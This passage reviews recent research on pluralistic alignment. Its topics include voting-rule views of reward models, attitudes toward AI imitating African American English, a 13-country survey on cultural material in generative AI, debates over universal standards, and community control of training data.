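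*Differential Voting* treats the same problem as a choice among voting rules. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note that fitting an ordinary reward model amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it wins its comparisons. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions together. An and colleagues therefore propose training formulas that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose one openly. This answers the complaint that the rule is hidden, but a minority may still lose under whichever rule the developer picks.

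### Do people want a model to imitate them?

In *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used writing tools and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Each participant spent three minutes writing gossip as if texting a best friend. A researcher then asked ChatGPT to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular, and discussed the result with the participant.

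One participant gave the continuation an "A for effort". Another compared it to the way Black characters speak in films from the 1970s, called it "almost disrespectful", and was uncomfortable hearing the community's language from a machine at all. But two others wanted tools to write more African American English, and even the strongest critic accepted that a model might sometimes use the dialect if it avoided stereotypes.

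Many participants valued help with professional writing. Many also disliked corrections that treated their language as a mistake, and several described seeing familiar names underlined as errors. The sample was only 13 people, who came largely from the lead researcher's social networks. Twelve were under 35, and ten had at least a bachelor's degree.

A better model could resolve the objection that the imitation is poor, but not the objection that the dialect should stay within the community. The study cannot show how many people hold each view, because participants saw only ChatGPT's attempt and not a convincing imitation.

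*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey about culture in general. The researchers, most of them at Google, questioned 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. The share who said that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Cameroon had only 56 participants, but the share was nearly as high in the United Arab Emirates (42%) and Italy (41%).

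The figures don't support the "significant global consensus" the researchers describe that some parts of culture should be off limits. No country had a majority who said yes, and in eight of the 13, more people said no than yes. Between 21% and 36% were unsure.

People in every country mentioned religion and tradition when explaining what to exclude, giving examples such as prayers and ancestral libations. Others objected to particular uses. One Brazilian respondent opposed showing samba or Carnival commercially and out of context, and one Indian respondent wanted no stereotypes. A yes to excluding something could therefore mean that a model should never depict it or that the model should depict it properly.

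The researchers propose banning the most sacred material and requiring strict accuracy for other religious objects. They also suggest adjusting how often a model refuses requests according to the user's region, which could let a national majority decide what a minority may make. The researchers acknowledge that national averages can erase minorities. One respondent in the United Arab Emirates, for example, named the pyramids and Egyptian monuments, an answer that a national average could erase.

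Pluralistic alignment can accommodate some of these wishes by separating understanding from imitation. A model could understand a message in African American English, leave its spelling alone and answer in its own voice unless the user asks otherwise. This fits the earlier finding that native speakers usually preferred chatbot replies with less dialect grammar. This approach doesn't settle what to do when one member of a community asks for an imitation and another objects.

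### Should some standards apply to everyone?

Other critics think pluralistic alignment respects people's existing values too much. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that every model should aim to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the law. They would keep pluralism for language, conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. Their main evidence is that raters reward flattery and agreement even though people say they want accurate answers.

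This position causes little difficulty for most cultural forms. A ghazal or a polite greeting is neither true nor false, and Kazeev and Phan explicitly leave room for differences in how people speak and write. Many pluralists also accept common limits. Ratto and colleagues call for constraints based on safety and rights, and *PLURAL* acknowledges that faithfully representing a culture can mean reproducing harmful bias. The dispute is largely about whether common limits or cultural representation should take priority.

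The requirement to obey the law could matter more to minorities. Some governments have suppressed minority languages. Kazeev and Phan expect companies to obey laws that require them to omit material, but to read those laws narrowly and tell users about them. A model could meet all their standards and still omit a cultural form that a government dislikes.

Someone also has to judge whether a model meets the standards. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) discusses scores that separate a principled change of mind from giving in to the user. If only researchers in machine learning and philosophy design such a score, it will tend to count deference to Indigenous or other unfamiliar ways of reasoning as giving in. Kazeev and Phan would rely on outside checks such as forecast accuracy. These checks work for factual claims, but forecast accuracy can't show whether an elder's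 way of telling a story is the right one.

### Who controls the data?

Other critics see power as the central problem. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) separates three sources of misalignment: the goals developers give a system, what people can find out about it, and whose interests count. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A model might reproduce a dialect perfectly while its speakers have no way to learn where the recordings came from or to object to their use. LaCroix therefore argues that alignment needs institutions through which affected communities can challenge decisions.

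*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a system can offer many different answers while sorting them under labels that the people concerned never chose, such as "world music" in music datasets. The paper also reviews projects in which communities contributed data, and finds little evidence about whether those communities kept control over how the data was later published, revised and used.

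Defenders of pluralistic alignment can reply that control over data doesn't replace work on the model. A community that owns its recordings still needs a training method that doesn't suppress the rare ones. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed and who approved each viewpoint in a dataset, and Ratto and colleagues want systems to show users which populations contributed to an answer. These measures would help a community find and challenge mistakes, but only if the developer has to respond. Communities that participate may also end up doing unpaid work for developers.

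*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many communities, particularly Indigenous groups, don't want anyone to collect their data and opinions for training AI, and calls on developers to respect a right to opt out. If a community opts out, a model will learn about its songs and ceremonies only from outsiders' descriptions, unless the developer removes those too.
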